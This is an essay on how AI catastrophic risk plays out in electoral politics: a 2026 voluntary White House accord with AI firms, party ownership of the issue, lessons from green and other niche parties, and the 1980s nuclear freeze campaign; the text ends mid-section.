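On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an accord on AI at the White House with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies promised four voluntary steps, including robust internal controls, an independent external auditor to check that the controls work, and a board committee at each company to evaluate the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord also covers protections against AI systems gaining unintended access (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact,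 back data centre expansion*).

Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text states that turning the steps into laws and regulations may make sense over time. Critics told the Associated Press that the language was vague and that companies should not police themselves. Some of the companies were already taking or had promised some of these steps. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

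The administration then set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It held its first official meeting on 15 October, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), and has until mid-February to decide how the government should handle the technology. Its members agreed to commission a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of AI models, which covers most of what people mean by catastrophic risk. They did not discuss new laws.

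In early December the six companies accepted deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

- by 31 December 2026, form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls;
- by 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls;
- also by 31 January, aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

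The promises are still voluntary, and no deadline applies to the auditors' work itself.

Two days after the midterms, Sean Spicer, Trump's first White House press secretary, argued in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* (Spicer, 2026) that his party had lost ground on AI safety and could win the issue by 2028 by writing the accord into law. The polls only partly support his claim that Republicans lost ground. The party fell behind on data centers, if Hart Research is right, but in September it was about level with Democrats on AI as a whole.

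His remedy fits the research on ownership fairly well. Neither party owns the subject, and Egan found that the parties that own an issue are the ones that legislate on it. Many Republican voters would also welcome a law. In a May poll of Republican voters for the Future of Life Institute, 79 percent wanted the government to test AI models before release, according to Fortune (2026). That month, more than 60 Trump loyalists, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, signed a letter urging Trump to test and approve powerful models.

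A House bill that members of both parties introduced in July could give Congress a starting point. It would require audits and transparency reports from developers of frontier models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, said in September that guardrails for such models made sense to him.

Trump is the main obstacle. *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) reports that he did not share Thune's view that Congress should act. On the day he signed the accord, he promised never to stifle the technology. In May he had backed off an executive order on AI after pressure from technology billionaires, though the order would reportedly have set up only a voluntary process for agencies to evaluate some models. Some conservatives agree with him. *Trump understands the real risk is if AI isn't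 powerful enough* (Doescher, 2026) argues the opposite of what Spicer argued in the same newspaper.

The accord may also be too mild to impress the voters Spicer has in mind. In the Future of Life Institute's poll on government testing, 87 percent of Republican voters wanted the government to have the power to block a model that threatens national security. Under the accord, the companies hire their own auditors and nobody can block a model. If a law copied the accord, a Democratic candidate could promise something stricter.

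Republicans will also need Democratic votes for any bill once the new Democratic majority in Congress takes over in January. If both parties pass the law, voters will have little reason to credit one over the other. That might still suit Republicans, because a party that is behind on an issue benefits when voters no longer see a difference between the parties. Clinton gained this way by removing crime as a reason to vote against him.

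### The Democratic bid

Democrats have mostly tried to connect AI to issues on which they already have a reputation. Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* compares their campaign to protect children from chatbots to the fight against tobacco companies in the 1990s, and describes their attacks on Big Tech as familiar anti-billionaire politics. Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut said the AI industry controls Trump's White House. When Trump dropped his executive order, Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona complained that policy depended on which billionaire had phoned the president last, according to *Kelly Posts Piece on Trump Folding to Big Tech on AI*, from his office.

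This approach uses the party's existing reputation instead of waiting years for a new one. Its weakness is that the parties' records are fairly similar. Semafor notes that all but one Republican senator joined every Democrat in opposing a federal ban on state AI laws. The industry is also hard to cast as the villain, because the heads of some leading AI companies have called for regulation and a slowdown. Doescher mocks Democrats for following them in lockstep.

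Some Democrats have campaigned on safety more directly. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that in September a group of House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards. Casar's bill with Sanders to ban superintelligence goes much further, but two politicians cannot give a party a reputation. Voters may also trust a particular candidate on AI without trusting the party.

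Most of the party's money went to ads that mentioned data centers. Advertisers spent $311 million on such ads in 137 races across 42 states, according to figures from Climate Power's memo reported by NJTODAY.NEWS. Democrats accounted for $234 million of that and Republicans for $71 million.

If catastrophic risk decided the votes of 10 percent of the electorate, and those voters split as AP-NORC's respondents did on AI, the Democrats' lead would grow by 0.10 × (23 − 21) = 0.2 points. If data centers decided the votes of the same 10 percent, and they split by Hart Research's margin, the lead would grow by 2.1 points. Even if Hart Research's margin is twice the true one, a Democratic campaign would do much better to spend its money on an advertisement about electricity bills. Republicans have just as little to gain from raising catastrophic risk while trust is nearly even, which gives smaller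 parties and politicians willing to act on their own an opportunity to take up the issue.

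## Small parties and politicians who take up a new issue

In political science, an issue entrepreneur is a party or politician that promotes an issue the established parties neglect and takes a position on it far from the usual one. A niche party competes mainly on one or a few neglected issues. Green parties, the best-documented example, began with almost no votes in the 1970s and later helped govern several European countries.

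### Who has a reason to try

Edward Carmines and James Stimson argued in the 1980s that new issues in American politics come from the losing side. A party that keeps winning has no reason to change the subject. Hobolt and de Vries (2015), in *Issue entrepreneurship and multiparty competition*, adapted this idea to countries with many parties, where losing is harder to define because a party can lose votes and still join the government. They expected a party to take up a neglected issue if it:

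- had never been in government;
- had lost votes at the last election;
- stood far from the average party on the main line of conflict, usually left against right.

Raising a new issue can put off voters, divide the party and annoy possible coalition partners, though a party that nobody would invite into a coalition can ignore the last of these risks.

Hobolt and de Vries tested the theory on European integration, using experts' ratings of party positions and surveys of voters in 14 countries between 1984 and 2006. Losing parties were more likely to take up the issue, but only if they were united on it and expected it to win votes.

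The theory is about parties, but it describes Senator Sanders fairly well. He is one of the most left-wing senators, lost the Democratic presidential nomination in 2016 and 2020, and chose a proposal that polled well. The Democratic Party was also out of power when he announced his bill to ban superintelligence. It didn't adopt the bill, perhaps because its politicians disagreed about how far to restrict AI.

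### How large parties respond

Meguid (2005), in *Competition Between Unequals*, argued that similar small parties do well in one country and badly in another in large part because of how large parties respond to them. In Downs's theory, a large party can only move closer to a small party's position or further from it. Meguid argued that the large party's response also changes how much voters care about the issue and which party they trust on it.

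| What the large party does | Importance of the issue to voters | Who owns the issue | Distance between the parties | Small party's vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | Stays low or falls | No change | No change | Falls |
| Adopts the small party's policy | Rises | Shifts to the large party | Shrinks | Falls |
| Opposes the policy | Rises | Small party's hold gets stronger | Grows | Rises |

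Suppose 200 of a country's 1,000 voters want to pause AI, and only one small party promises a pause. If the large parties ignore the subject, perhaps 20 of the 200 care enough to vote for the small party. If a large party promises a pause too, the publicity might make 80 people care, but 65 of them choose the large party because it can get into government, leaving the small party with 15 votes. If both large parties attack the idea, the same 80 people care, but only the small party offers a pause, so it might get 60 votes.

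A large party can therefore use a small one to hurt its main rival. Meguid's 2008 book, *Party Competition between Unequals*, applies this to France, where the Socialists could gain by loudly opposing the National Front. Their opposition kept immigration in the news, and the National Front took many of its votes from the mainstream right.

Meguid tested the theory on the vote shares of green and radical-right parties in 17 Western European countries from 1970 to 2000. When the main center-left and center-right parties both opposed a small party's central policy, its vote share was about six percentage points higher. When they ignored the issue or adopted the policy, its vote share was substantially lower.

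Six points is a lot for a party that needs 5 percent to enter parliament. But the estimate probably reflects the radical right more than the greens. *Fertile soil* (Grant and Tilley 2018) points out that Meguid's later book has no case in which both main parties opposed a green party.

### The British Greens in 1989

In June 1989 the British Green Party won 14.9 percent of the vote in the European Parliament election and overtook the Liberals as the third-largest party. *Stealing the Environmental Title* (Meguid 2009) reports that Green candidates beat Labour's in six constituencies and threatened the Conservatives in two of their safe seats. The party had averaged 8 percent in local elections a month earlier. MORI polls showed that the environment had passed unemployment as the country's most important problem.

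The Greens won no seats, because each constituency elected only the candidate with the most votes. A decade later Britain switched to proportional representation for European elections, and the Greens won two seats with about 6 percent of the vote.

Within about a year of the 1989 result, the Conservatives, Labour and the Liberal Democrats had each responded with a policy paper on the environment, according to IES, a British professional body for environmental scientists. In the 1992 general election the Greens won about half a percent of the vote. Meguid's theory predicts such a low vote when every large party adopts a small party's policy.

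Other explanations fit the fall in the Green vote equally well. In 1989 the Liberals had just been through a messy merger and the Conservatives were unpopular. Labour had given up its promise of unilateral nuclear disarmament, and turnout was low because few people cared about the European Parliament, according to *The greening of British politics*. Some Green voters were probably protesting about these things and had no reason to do so again in 1992. Rüdig, Franklin and Bennie found in *Up and Down with the Greens* that the 1989 vote was an environmental protest that did not change anyone's lasting party loyalties. They argued that support for the Greens could rise because of cycles in public attention, the economy and elections, but was bound to fall again.

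The timing also fits poorly with Meguid's theory. Margaret Thatcher, the Conservative prime minister, gave a well-known speech about global warming in September 1988, nine months before the Greens' best result. Her speech may have helped them at first by making the environment seem more important.

Meguid's theory predicts how many votes a small party wins, which is a poor measure of whether its issue succeeded. The Greens lost most of their voters, but openDemocracy attributes this partly to the government starting to adopt their policies. Campaigners who care more about passing a law than winning seats might think the lost votes were worth it.

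### Thresholds and movements in Germany

Many green parties grew out of protests against nuclear power. In West Germany, local green lists won seats in two state parliaments, Bremen's in 1979 and Baden-Württemberg's in 1980. Another list won 3.2 percent in the 1979 European election, too little for a seat but enough to receive several million marks in public campaign funding. The people who founded the national party in January 1980 already had members, money and some experience of office.

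The West German Greens won only 1.5 percent of the vote in the 1980 national election. Helmut Schmidt, the Social Democratic chancellor, and the Christian Democrats both supported nuclear power and the stationing of new American missiles in the country, so voters who opposed either had no large party to choose. In March 1983 the Greens won 5.6 percent and entered the national parliament with 28 seats. With roughly 200,000 fewer votes, they would have fallen below the 5 percent threshold and probably won no seats.

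The West German Greens won 8.3 percent of the vote in 1987. In 1990, while other parties campaigned on reunification, the Greens put up posters saying that everyone was talking about Germany but they were talking about the weather. They won 4.8 percent in the west and lost all their seats there. An allied eastern group won eight seats, but only because that election applied the threshold for entering parliament separately in east and west. In 1998 the Greens joined the national government, which passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power. Merkel's government later delayed the phase-out, then reversed that decision after Fukushima.

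Green parties elsewhere had mixed success. Swiss voters elected the world's first green member of a national parliament, according to *Green parties and elections*, but the Swiss party then grew slowly. Finland's greens entered government in 1995, before Germany's. Denmark's Green Party never won more than 1.4 percent of the vote, although Meguid (2009), in *An Analysis of Niche Party Fortunes in Western Europe*, considers the country as environmentally friendly as Germany. Danish voters could already choose a left-wing party with strong environmental policies, and the threshold for entering parliament is only 2 percent, so a high barrier was not the main problem.

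Grant and Tilley compared 347 elections in 32 countries between 1970 and 2015. Green parties won 2.4 percent of the vote on average, including elections in which none ran. They did better in countries that were rich, got much of their electricity from nuclear power, or had more powerful regional governments. They did worse when unemployment was high. The green vote differed by 1.4 to 2 points between a country well above average on one of these measures and a country well below it.

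People had nuclear plants nearby to object to, and small parties could win their first seats in regional parliaments and show there that they could do the work.

The number of seats per district, which largely determines how proportional an election is, had almost no effect on the green vote, but it does affect how many seats those votes win, as the British result in 1989 shows. People seem willing to vote for a small party even when the rules make it hard for that party to win seats, at least if they want to send a message.

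### When copying stops working

The large parties' responses made no significant difference to the green vote in Grant and Tilley's main analysis. When they took the age of the green party into account, they found that adopting its policies hurt young parties and helped old ones. Their estimates give this formula for the change in the green vote, in percentage points, when at least one large party adopts green policies:

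change = −1.38 + 0.44 × (number of elections the green party has contested)

When other parties copy a green party's environmental positions, it loses about 0.9 points in its first election and almost nothing in its third, but gains about 1.3 points by its sixth. Grant and Tilley argue that copying always makes the environment more important to voters, and that voters who already trust an older green party on the issue then vote for it.

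The British Greens don't fit this pattern. They had contested five general elections by 1989, including those under two earlier names, so the formula predicts that the large parties' new policies would help them in 1992. But they had no seats in the national parliament, and voters had little reason to think of them as an established party. Years spent in parliament may matter more than the number of elections contested.

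Large parties have another reason to be careful with an issue that a small party owns. *Niche Party Success and Mainstream Party Policy Shifts* (Abou-Chadi, 2014) examined 521 manifestos from 16 Western European countries between 1980 and 2011. It compared each established party with itself over time, so that lasting differences between countries could not distort the result. For every extra percentage point of the vote a green party had won at the previous national election, the established parties cut the share of their manifestos about the environment and industrial growth by about 0.46 percentage points. They did not significantly change their position on these issues. The cut was larger among right-wing parties.

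Radical-right parties had the opposite effect. As they gained votes, established parties wrote more about multiculturalism and took a harder line on it. Abou-Chadi gives two reasons for the difference:

- A clean environment is largely a valence issue, and voters trust the greens to deliver it. Among people who named the environment as a top problem in six countries, 42 percent thought a green party was the most competent to deal with it. Only 16 percent of those who named immigration said the same of a radical-right party.
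- Immigration is a position issue, and some people who are left-wing on economics want less of it. A conservative party can win them over by talking about immigration, but no similar group is available to a party that talks about the environment.

Another study, by Spoon, Hobolt and de Vries, had found that parties wrote more about the environment when greens did well. Abou-Chadi thinks they got this result because they compared different countries, and voters in some countries care more about the environment, which helps green parties and also leads other parties to write about it. The British policy papers of 1990 don't contradict his result, because he counted only national elections, and the British Greens had never done well in one.

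If a small party became the recognized authority on AI catastrophe, the large parties might talk about it less, even though only they could pass a law. This is more likely if the small party campaigns on preventing disaster, a valence issue, where nearly all voters want the same outcome. A pause in AI development is a position issue like immigration, where voters disagree about the goal, so a large party could win some voters by changing its position.

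### Staying distinct

Advice to move to the center doesn't suit small parties. Adams, Clark, Ezrow and Glasgow (2006), in *Are Niche Parties Fundamentally Different from Mainstream Parties?*, found that communist, green and extreme nationalist parties in Western Europe lost votes when they moderated their policies between 1976 and 1998, while mainstream parties did not lose votes in the same way. Ezrow (2008), in *On the inverse relationship between votes and proximity for niche parties*, compared parties in 12 countries and found that niche parties far from the center won more votes than those close to it.

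Neither result proves that a party should be as extreme as possible. A party may moderate because it is already losing support, and the least popular extreme parties may be missing from the data. But a small party's supporters have usually chosen it for one policy, and if it softens that policy, they might as well vote for a party that can win. By this logic, an AI-risk party that dropped a pause in favor of "responsible innovation" would lose its voters and attract few new ones.

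The evidence is mixed on whether small parties gain from adding new issues. Parties that represent regional minorities tend to lose votes when they broaden their program, according to *Ethno-Regional Parties Cannot Be Everything to Everyone*. But the German Greens gained from adding feminism and minority rights to their environmental policies, according to studies that Grant and Tilley cite.

Election Analysis' *The Greens* recounts how Britain's Greens rebuilt their support after 1992 through years of local campaigning and the proportional elections introduced in the late 1990s. In 2026 their candidate Hannah Spencer won a parliamentary by-election in Gorton and Denton, in Greater Manchester. Barnes, in *Have the Greens really forgotten about the environment*, supposes that her voters cared about Gaza and punishing the other parties as well as the environment. Climate Outreach, a British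 charity, noted that critics were by then accusing the party of "hardly talking" about climate. An AI-risk party that lasted fifty years might also come to win elections on other issues.

A small party's success can also strengthen its opponents. *Green Party Entry and Conservative Backlash* (Arend, Ellger and Valentim, 2025) found that support for the Christian Democrats rose after the Greens entered German state parliaments. Conservative voters became more hostile to the Greens, mainly because they disapproved of how the party behaved.

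### Which parties talk about AI

An AI-risk party would have little room if other parties had already taken up the issue. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg 2026) provides the broadest evidence on this, but only for AI's effects on work. Chueri and Törnberg collected about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments, including the US House of Representatives, from January 2023 to April 2026. They searched the speeches for AI-related words and had a language model decide which of the matching speeches were about work. The model agreed with a human coder on 97.8 percent of 538 test speeches.

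Between 2023 and early 2026, the share of speeches that mentioned AI or similar technology rose from about 1.1 to 1.7 percent, and the share of those that dealt with work rose from 18 to 34 percent. Multiplying these shares shows that speeches about AI and work roughly tripled, from 0.2 to 0.6 percent of all speeches, but were still rare.

No family of parties talked about the subject much more than the others. They differed in what they said:

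| Party family | View of AI's effect on work | Most common response |
|---|---|---|
| Radical left | Threat in about 90% of speeches that took a view, opportunity in under a third | Regulate or restrict |
| Greens | More often a threat | Evenly split between regulating and promoting AI |
| Social democrats | Threat and opportunity about equally | Promote and invest |
| Liberals, conservatives, Christian democrats | Opportunity in 80–86%, threat in about a third | Promote and invest |
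| Radical right | Opportunity about as often as the mainstream right, threat slightly more often | Promote and invest |

Across all parties, 55 percent of the responses speakers proposed were promotion and investment, 22 percent were regulation and restriction, and 21 percent were training. Only 2 percent were compensation for people who lose out, such as unemployment benefits. Among speeches about regulation, the largest group (36 percent) dealt with copyright and the protection of artists and the media. A pause would count as a restriction, but these figures suggest that few politicians were calling for anything like one.

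The theory of issue entrepreneurs partly predicts the parties' positions on AI. Parties in government were more positive about AI than opposition parties, and the radical left, which seldom governs, was the most critical. But radical-right parties praised AI, usually as a matter of national strength, even though they have often been outsiders too and workers whose jobs are exposed to automation are more likely to vote for them. If one of these parties turned against AI, it would already have voters receptive to that position.

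Chueri and Törnberg did not measure how often politicians mention extinction, biological weapons or loss of control, so a party could have talked about catastrophe often without affecting these results. On AI and work, at least, parties may be lagging behind public unease, though Chueri and Törnberg caution that the surveys and speeches cover different countries and years.

### Could an AI-risk party win seats?

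An AI-risk party would share some of the greens' advantages. The countries where AI is most widely used are mostly rich. People can see data centers, organize against them and vote on them locally, as they can with nuclear plants. In most parliaments no party yet owns the issue.

The greens had a large protest movement before they had a party, and their voters feared the nuclear plants themselves. People who oppose a data center mostly fear higher bills and noise rather than AI itself, so a party that recruited them would soon have members who cared more about these local problems than about superintelligence.

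The share of voters a small party needs to win seats depends on the country. In The Argument's American survey, about 2 percent of voters both expected extinction from AI and ranked AI as a top issue. If the same were true in the Netherlands, where the threshold is only 0.67 percent, and all of them voted for an AI-risk party, it would win about 3 of the 150 seats in parliament. In Germany, where the threshold is higher, it would win none. If only a quarter of them voted for it, it would win no seats in either country.

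The Dutch Party for the Animals shows what might happen to an AI-risk party. Like an AI-risk party, it asks people to vote on a moral concern rather than on their own finances. It was founded in 2002 and entered parliament in 2006 with 1.8 percent of the vote and two seats. It has stayed in parliament since, helped by the low Dutch threshold for winning seats.

Germany's Pirate Party is closer to AI in subject. It formed in 2006 around internet freedom and copyright, when few voters cared about either. In 2011, after internet regulation had become a public controversy, it won 8.9 percent in Berlin, and it soon had seats in four state parliaments. Then its leaders quarreled in public. In June 2013 Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by American intelligence agencies, which should have helped the party. Three months later the Pirates won 2.2 percent in the national election. The revelations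 had made the party's issue more important, but by then few voters trusted the party to deal with it.

Some campaigns built around AI have come from enthusiasts. In Japan, an AI engineer named Takahiro Anno founded Team Mirai to bring more technology into politics, and in July 2025 it won a seat in the upper house with about 2.6 percent of the national list vote. In Britain's 2024 general election, a businessman ran in Brighton as "AI Steve", with a chatbot that would help set his policies, and received 179 votes. Neither campaign tested whether people would vote for a party that warns about AI. Team Mirai shows that a new party can win a seat within months of its founding by campaigning on technology, if the share of votes required is low enough.

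### Why Americans run in primaries instead

An AI-risk party would have little chance of winning a seat in the United States because elections there are winner-take-all. Such elections tend to sustain two large parties, partly because voters give up on candidates who seem bound to lose. Political scientists call this tendency Duverger's law.

Voters don't always give up on trailing candidates in time to avoid splitting the vote. Myatt (2007) discusses New York's 1970 Senate election, in which two liberals, Charles Goodell and Richard Ottinger, won about 61 percent between them, but James Buckley of the small Conservative Party won the seat with 39. Third parties rarely win like this. More often, a small party takes votes from the large party closest to it. In 2000 Ralph Nader, the Green candidate for president, received about 97,000 votes in Florida, which George W. Bush won by 537. Many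 Democrats still blame the Greens for that defeat.

An American who founds a party to stop superintelligence could therefore help elect the candidate who cares least about the issue. People who expect a new party to fail tend to form interest groups and pressure existing parties instead, according to a 1998 study by Joseph Willey that Grant and Tilley quote.

Politicians who take up AI risk can also run in a party's primary. An outsider with enough signatures can usually get on the ballot without the approval of party leaders. If she loses, she hasn't split the vote in November, and if she wins, she gets the votes of people who always support that party, whatever they think about AI. Since the candidates in a primary usually all belong to the same party, voters can't choose by party loyalty, and a single issue can more easily decide their vote.

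Eugene McCarthy, a Democratic senator, ran against President Lyndon Johnson in 1968 over the Vietnam War. He won 42 percent in the New Hampshire primary to Johnson's 49, and Johnson dropped out less than three weeks later. Philip Converse and his colleagues found that among McCarthy voters who were unhappy with Johnson's war policy, those who wanted a harder line outnumbered those who wanted to withdraw by nearly three to two. As with the British Greens in 1989, much of the vote was a protest, but it affected Johnson as if the voters had all agreed with McCarthy.

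The three choices that rival parties have in Meguid's theory also exist inside a primary. Sanders, an independent, won about 43 percent of the vote in the 2016 Democratic presidential primaries. He lost to Hillary Clinton, but the party's platform that year adopted his call for a 15-dollar minimum wage. A large party that adopts a defeated primary candidate's policy doesn't risk strengthening a separate party.

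A candidate can also win a primary with few votes. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez won about 17,000 when she defeated a senior House Democrat in New York in 2018. She took office in January 2019 and the next month introduced the Green New Deal, a plan for climate and jobs. In 2026 Alex Bores in New York and Scott Wiener in California, both state legislators who had written AI safety bills, ran for Congress as Democrats rather than through a new party.

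A niche party in a coalition can have more power over policy than a candidate who wins a primary. In 1998 Germany's Greens won 6.7 percent of the vote, and the Social Democrats needed them for a majority. The Greens got three ministries, including the environment ministry, and eventually a law to close Germany's nuclear reactors. A faction that won the same share in every American primary would win no nominations, so it would have to concentrate on a few districts or persuade candidates who would win anyway to adopt its policy.

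## The nuclear weapons freeze of the 1980s

The nuclear freeze campaign pressed the existing parties instead of founding a new one, as Americans who fear a catastrophe usually do. It asked the United States and the Soviet Union to simultaneously stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. No country had used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so the campaign depended on warnings, as campaigns about AI catastrophe mostly do. In 1982 about 18 million people voted on the proposal. Walter Mondale, the Democratic presidential candidate in 1984, endorsed it and lost 49 of the 50 states.

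### Forsberg's proposal

In 1979 several American peace groups wanted the United States to stop building nuclear weapons, whatever the Soviet Union did. That December, Randall Forsberg, a young defense researcher, told a meeting of activists that most Americans would agree with them if they asked both countries to stop. She then drafted a "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", which her institute and three peace organizations published in April 1980 (Wittner, *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*). She argued that the two arsenals were about equal, so a mutual halt would leave neither side behind and could lead to deep cuts later.

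Forsberg and a colleague planned to win over peace organizations, then large interest groups, then the general public, before bringing the issue into elections. Without waiting for this, supporters in western Massachusetts put a freeze resolution on the November 1980 ballot, and it passed in 59 of the 62 towns that voted. On the same day, Ronald Reagan, who had promised a military buildup, carried the state and won the presidency.

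The campaign worked hard to look respectable. It put its headquarters in St. Louis, far from the peace groups of the East Coast, and collected endorsements from churches, unions and professional associations. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed a freeze. On 12 June, a crowd marched to Central Park in New York. Wittner estimates that nearly a million people took part, while *Calling to Halt*, a chapter of a book on protest, estimates about 750,000.

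This growth probably had more to do with political and economic conditions than with good organizing. Meyer argues in *How to Save the World* that activists are always working on nuclear weapons, but the public joins them only when policy changes and experts become divided. Those losing the argument inside government then turn to the public for help. In the early 1980s the Senate had not ratified the latest arms treaty, spending on weapons was rising, and Reagan's officials spoke of being able to "prevail" in a nuclear war. The dissertation *Nuclear-freeze movement in the United States, 1979-1984* also cites recession and quarrels with European allies.

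### The 1982 referendums

Wisconsin voted first, in September 1982, and approved its measure by three to one, according to Ballotpedia's *Wisconsin International Nuclear Weapons Reduction Negotiations Advisory Question (September 1982)*. Nine more states, the District of Columbia and dozens of cities and counties voted that fall. Nukewatch's *New York City, 1982* reports about 10.7 million votes in favor out of 18 million. Wittner calls the combined vote the largest referendum on a single issue in American history.

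Most of the measures only required a state official to write to Washington. The District of Columbia's measure became a local law, the D.C. Council's *Nuclear Weapons Freeze Act of 1982* (1983). Montanans also voted against putting the MX, a new missile with ten warheads, in their state. Their declaration against it was still in state law two decades later, in Montana Legislative Services' *Montana Code Annotated 2001* (2001). The Montana vote count below is from *List of Montana ballot measures*, and the Massachusetts count is from the Massachusetts Secretary of the Commonwealth's *1982* results page.

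| Place | In favor | What the measure asked for | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 75.8% | Negotiate a mutual moratorium and reduction, with verification | Ballotpedia |
| Massachusetts | 73.7% | The same, in almost the same words | Massachusetts Secretary of the Commonwealth |
| District of Columbia | 69.8% | A nuclear weapons freeze | D.C. Council |
| New Jersey | 66.0% | A mutual freeze, with the savings going to human services and tax cuts | Ballotpedia |
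| Oregon | 61.6% | Propose that both countries halt immediately, in a way each can check | Ballotpedia |
| Rhode Island | 58.7% | Propose an immediate, mutual and verifiable freeze | Ballotpedia |
| North Dakota | 58.4% | Limit nuclear weapons | Ballotpedia |
| Montana | 57.4% | Oppose MX missiles in Montana and new nuclear weapons anywhere | *List of Montana ballot measures* |
| Michigan | 56.6% | Ask Washington to propose a freeze to the Soviet Union | Ballotpedia |
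| California | 52.3% | Propose that both countries halt immediately, in a way each can check | Official count |
| Arizona | 45.1% | Ask Washington for a mutual halt, and declare a Peace Sunday | Ballotpedia |

The two measures with the best results had the mildest wording. They asked the government to "work vigorously to negotiate" rather than to propose an immediate halt, although Massachusetts would probably have approved a stricter measure too. Polls on an AI pause show a similar pattern. In Arizona, the only state to reject the freeze, the ballot title mentioned a letter from the governor and a Peace Sunday but not nuclear weapons.

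Voters in some conservative places supported the freeze. *Nuclear freeze referendum OK'd in eight states* (Jagoda, 1982) reports that the campaign's leaders pointed to Suffolk County, New York, which was solidly Republican and voted in favor. A referendum lets people support a policy without abandoning their party, as the votes on local data centers did in 2026.

The Reagan administration campaigned against the freeze measures while denying it. Robert McFarlane, later Reagan's national security adviser, chaired a group of officials from the Pentagon, the CIA and other agencies that traveled the country to criticize the freeze. Reagan told Californians that a freeze would leave the country open to "nuclear blackmail". After the vote he claimed that foreign agents had helped start the movement, but the FBI's report contradicted him. The claim still did some damage, since 39 percent of Americans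 in a Time poll agreed that Communists had "duped" the movement's leaders.

The morning after the November vote, a CBS interviewer told a freeze organizer that the issue wasn't a top priority for voters. The Harvard Crimson's *Nuking the Freeze* (1982) cited this as an example of the press belittling the movement, but the interviewer may well have been right about the congressional elections. Six days earlier, The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Freeze Issue* had called the economy the most talked-about issue of the campaign, and the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *1982 Chicago Council Survey* described the ongoing recession as the country's worst since the Second World War.

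### What Congress did with it

Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, announced a freeze resolution in March 1982. That August a similar resolution failed in the House by two votes. The House elected that November was more favorable. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *A strong vote for nuclear freeze* (1982), CBS found that 55 percent of new members supported the freeze, compared with 49 percent of incumbents. On 4 May 1983 the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149, with about 60 Republicans in favor.

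By then opponents had spent weeks amending the resolution. Their most important change would cancel the freeze if the United States and the Soviet Union didn't agree on weapons reductions within a set time. The resolution also only called for negotiations, so the United States could keep building weapons until the Soviet Union signed an agreement. Douglas Waller's *Congress and the Nuclear Freeze* (1987) describes the fight. Waller took part as an aide to Edward Markey, the resolution's leading advocate in the House, so the book is a better guide to how members bargained than to how much the freeze mattered in the end.

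Some House members voted for both the freeze and new weapons. The House passed the freeze resolution and, later the same month, voted 239 to 186 to release money for the MX missile. At least 82 of its 435 members must have voted yes both times. Reagan had won over several moderate Democrats by promising to be more flexible in arms talks. The Senate, which had a Republican majority, voted 58 to 40 that October to set the freeze aside.

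### Seventy-two percent and a landslide

Five polls taken in 1983 found that an average of 72 percent favored the freeze and 20 percent opposed it, almost the same as in six polls from 1982. Few issues enter a presidential election with such a lead, and the freeze campaign formed a committee called Freeze Voter '84 to make use of it.

Senator Alan Cranston of California made the freeze the center of his 1984 presidential campaign, won about 2 percent in the New Hampshire primary and dropped out. Nearly every other Democrat in the race had also endorsed the freeze, so the issue gave primary voters little reason to choose him over his rivals.

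Mondale won the nomination and his party put the freeze in its platform. In November he lost to Reagan by 18 points in the popular vote and by 525 to 13 in the electoral college. Wittner cites no poll that measured how many voters considered arms control their main concern. The nearest figure is from ABC's exit polls. The Christian Science Monitor's *Voter mix is key to Reagan win* (1984) reports that 16 percent of voters had the freeze on their minds, and that two-thirds of them chose Mondale. As with the 2026 exit poll on data centers, the share who voted mainly on the issue was probably well below the share who had it in mind.

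The freeze improved Mondale's margin by at most about 10 points. This estimate assumes that the freeze decided the vote of everyone in that 16 percent, and that they would otherwise have voted like the rest of the electorate, which split about 64 to 36 for Reagan. The gain would then be 0.16 × (33 + 28), and without the freeze Mondale would have lost by 28 points instead of 18. Many of these voters were Democrats anyway, so the actual gain was much smaller.

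Reagan's enthusiasm for military strength also won votes. Eighteen percent of his supporters called it crucial, and they made up nearly 11 percent of the whole electorate. That is about the same share as the freeze-minded voters who chose Mondale, although the two questions differed. The figures in Time's *Election '84* (1984) are slightly better for the Democrats. One in five voters cited military spending as the main factor in their vote, and 61 percent of them chose Mondale. Military spending was the only issue that seemed to hurt Reagan.

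Many people who wanted a freeze also trusted Reagan with nuclear weapons. A Gallup poll reported in Christianity Today's *Evangelicals Are of Two Minds on Nuclear Weapons Issues* found that most evangelicals approved of his nuclear arms policies but would support a freeze under the right conditions. Their answers were similar overall to the general public's. If support for a freeze was still 72 percent among people who voted in 1984, when Reagan won about 59 percent, at least 30 percent of voters wanted a freeze and voted for him. These voters had an opinion on the issue, which is the first condition in *The American Voter*, but they had no strong reason to think Mondale would keep them safer.

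The day after the 1982 referendums, the Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982) conceded that the freeze had popular appeal, but argued that Americans had consistently rejected falling behind the Soviet Union and agreements that relied on Soviet honesty. Mondale seems to have accepted that he had to win voters' trust. In his second debate with Reagan, he attacked Reagan's competence more than his goals and accused him of not knowing that most Soviet missiles were on land (*The Second Presidential Debate of 1984*, transcript).

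### How the government absorbed the demand

On 17 April 1982, about five weeks after Kennedy and Hatfield announced their resolution, Reagan said that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a line he repeated for years. He told people protesting against nuclear war that he was with them.

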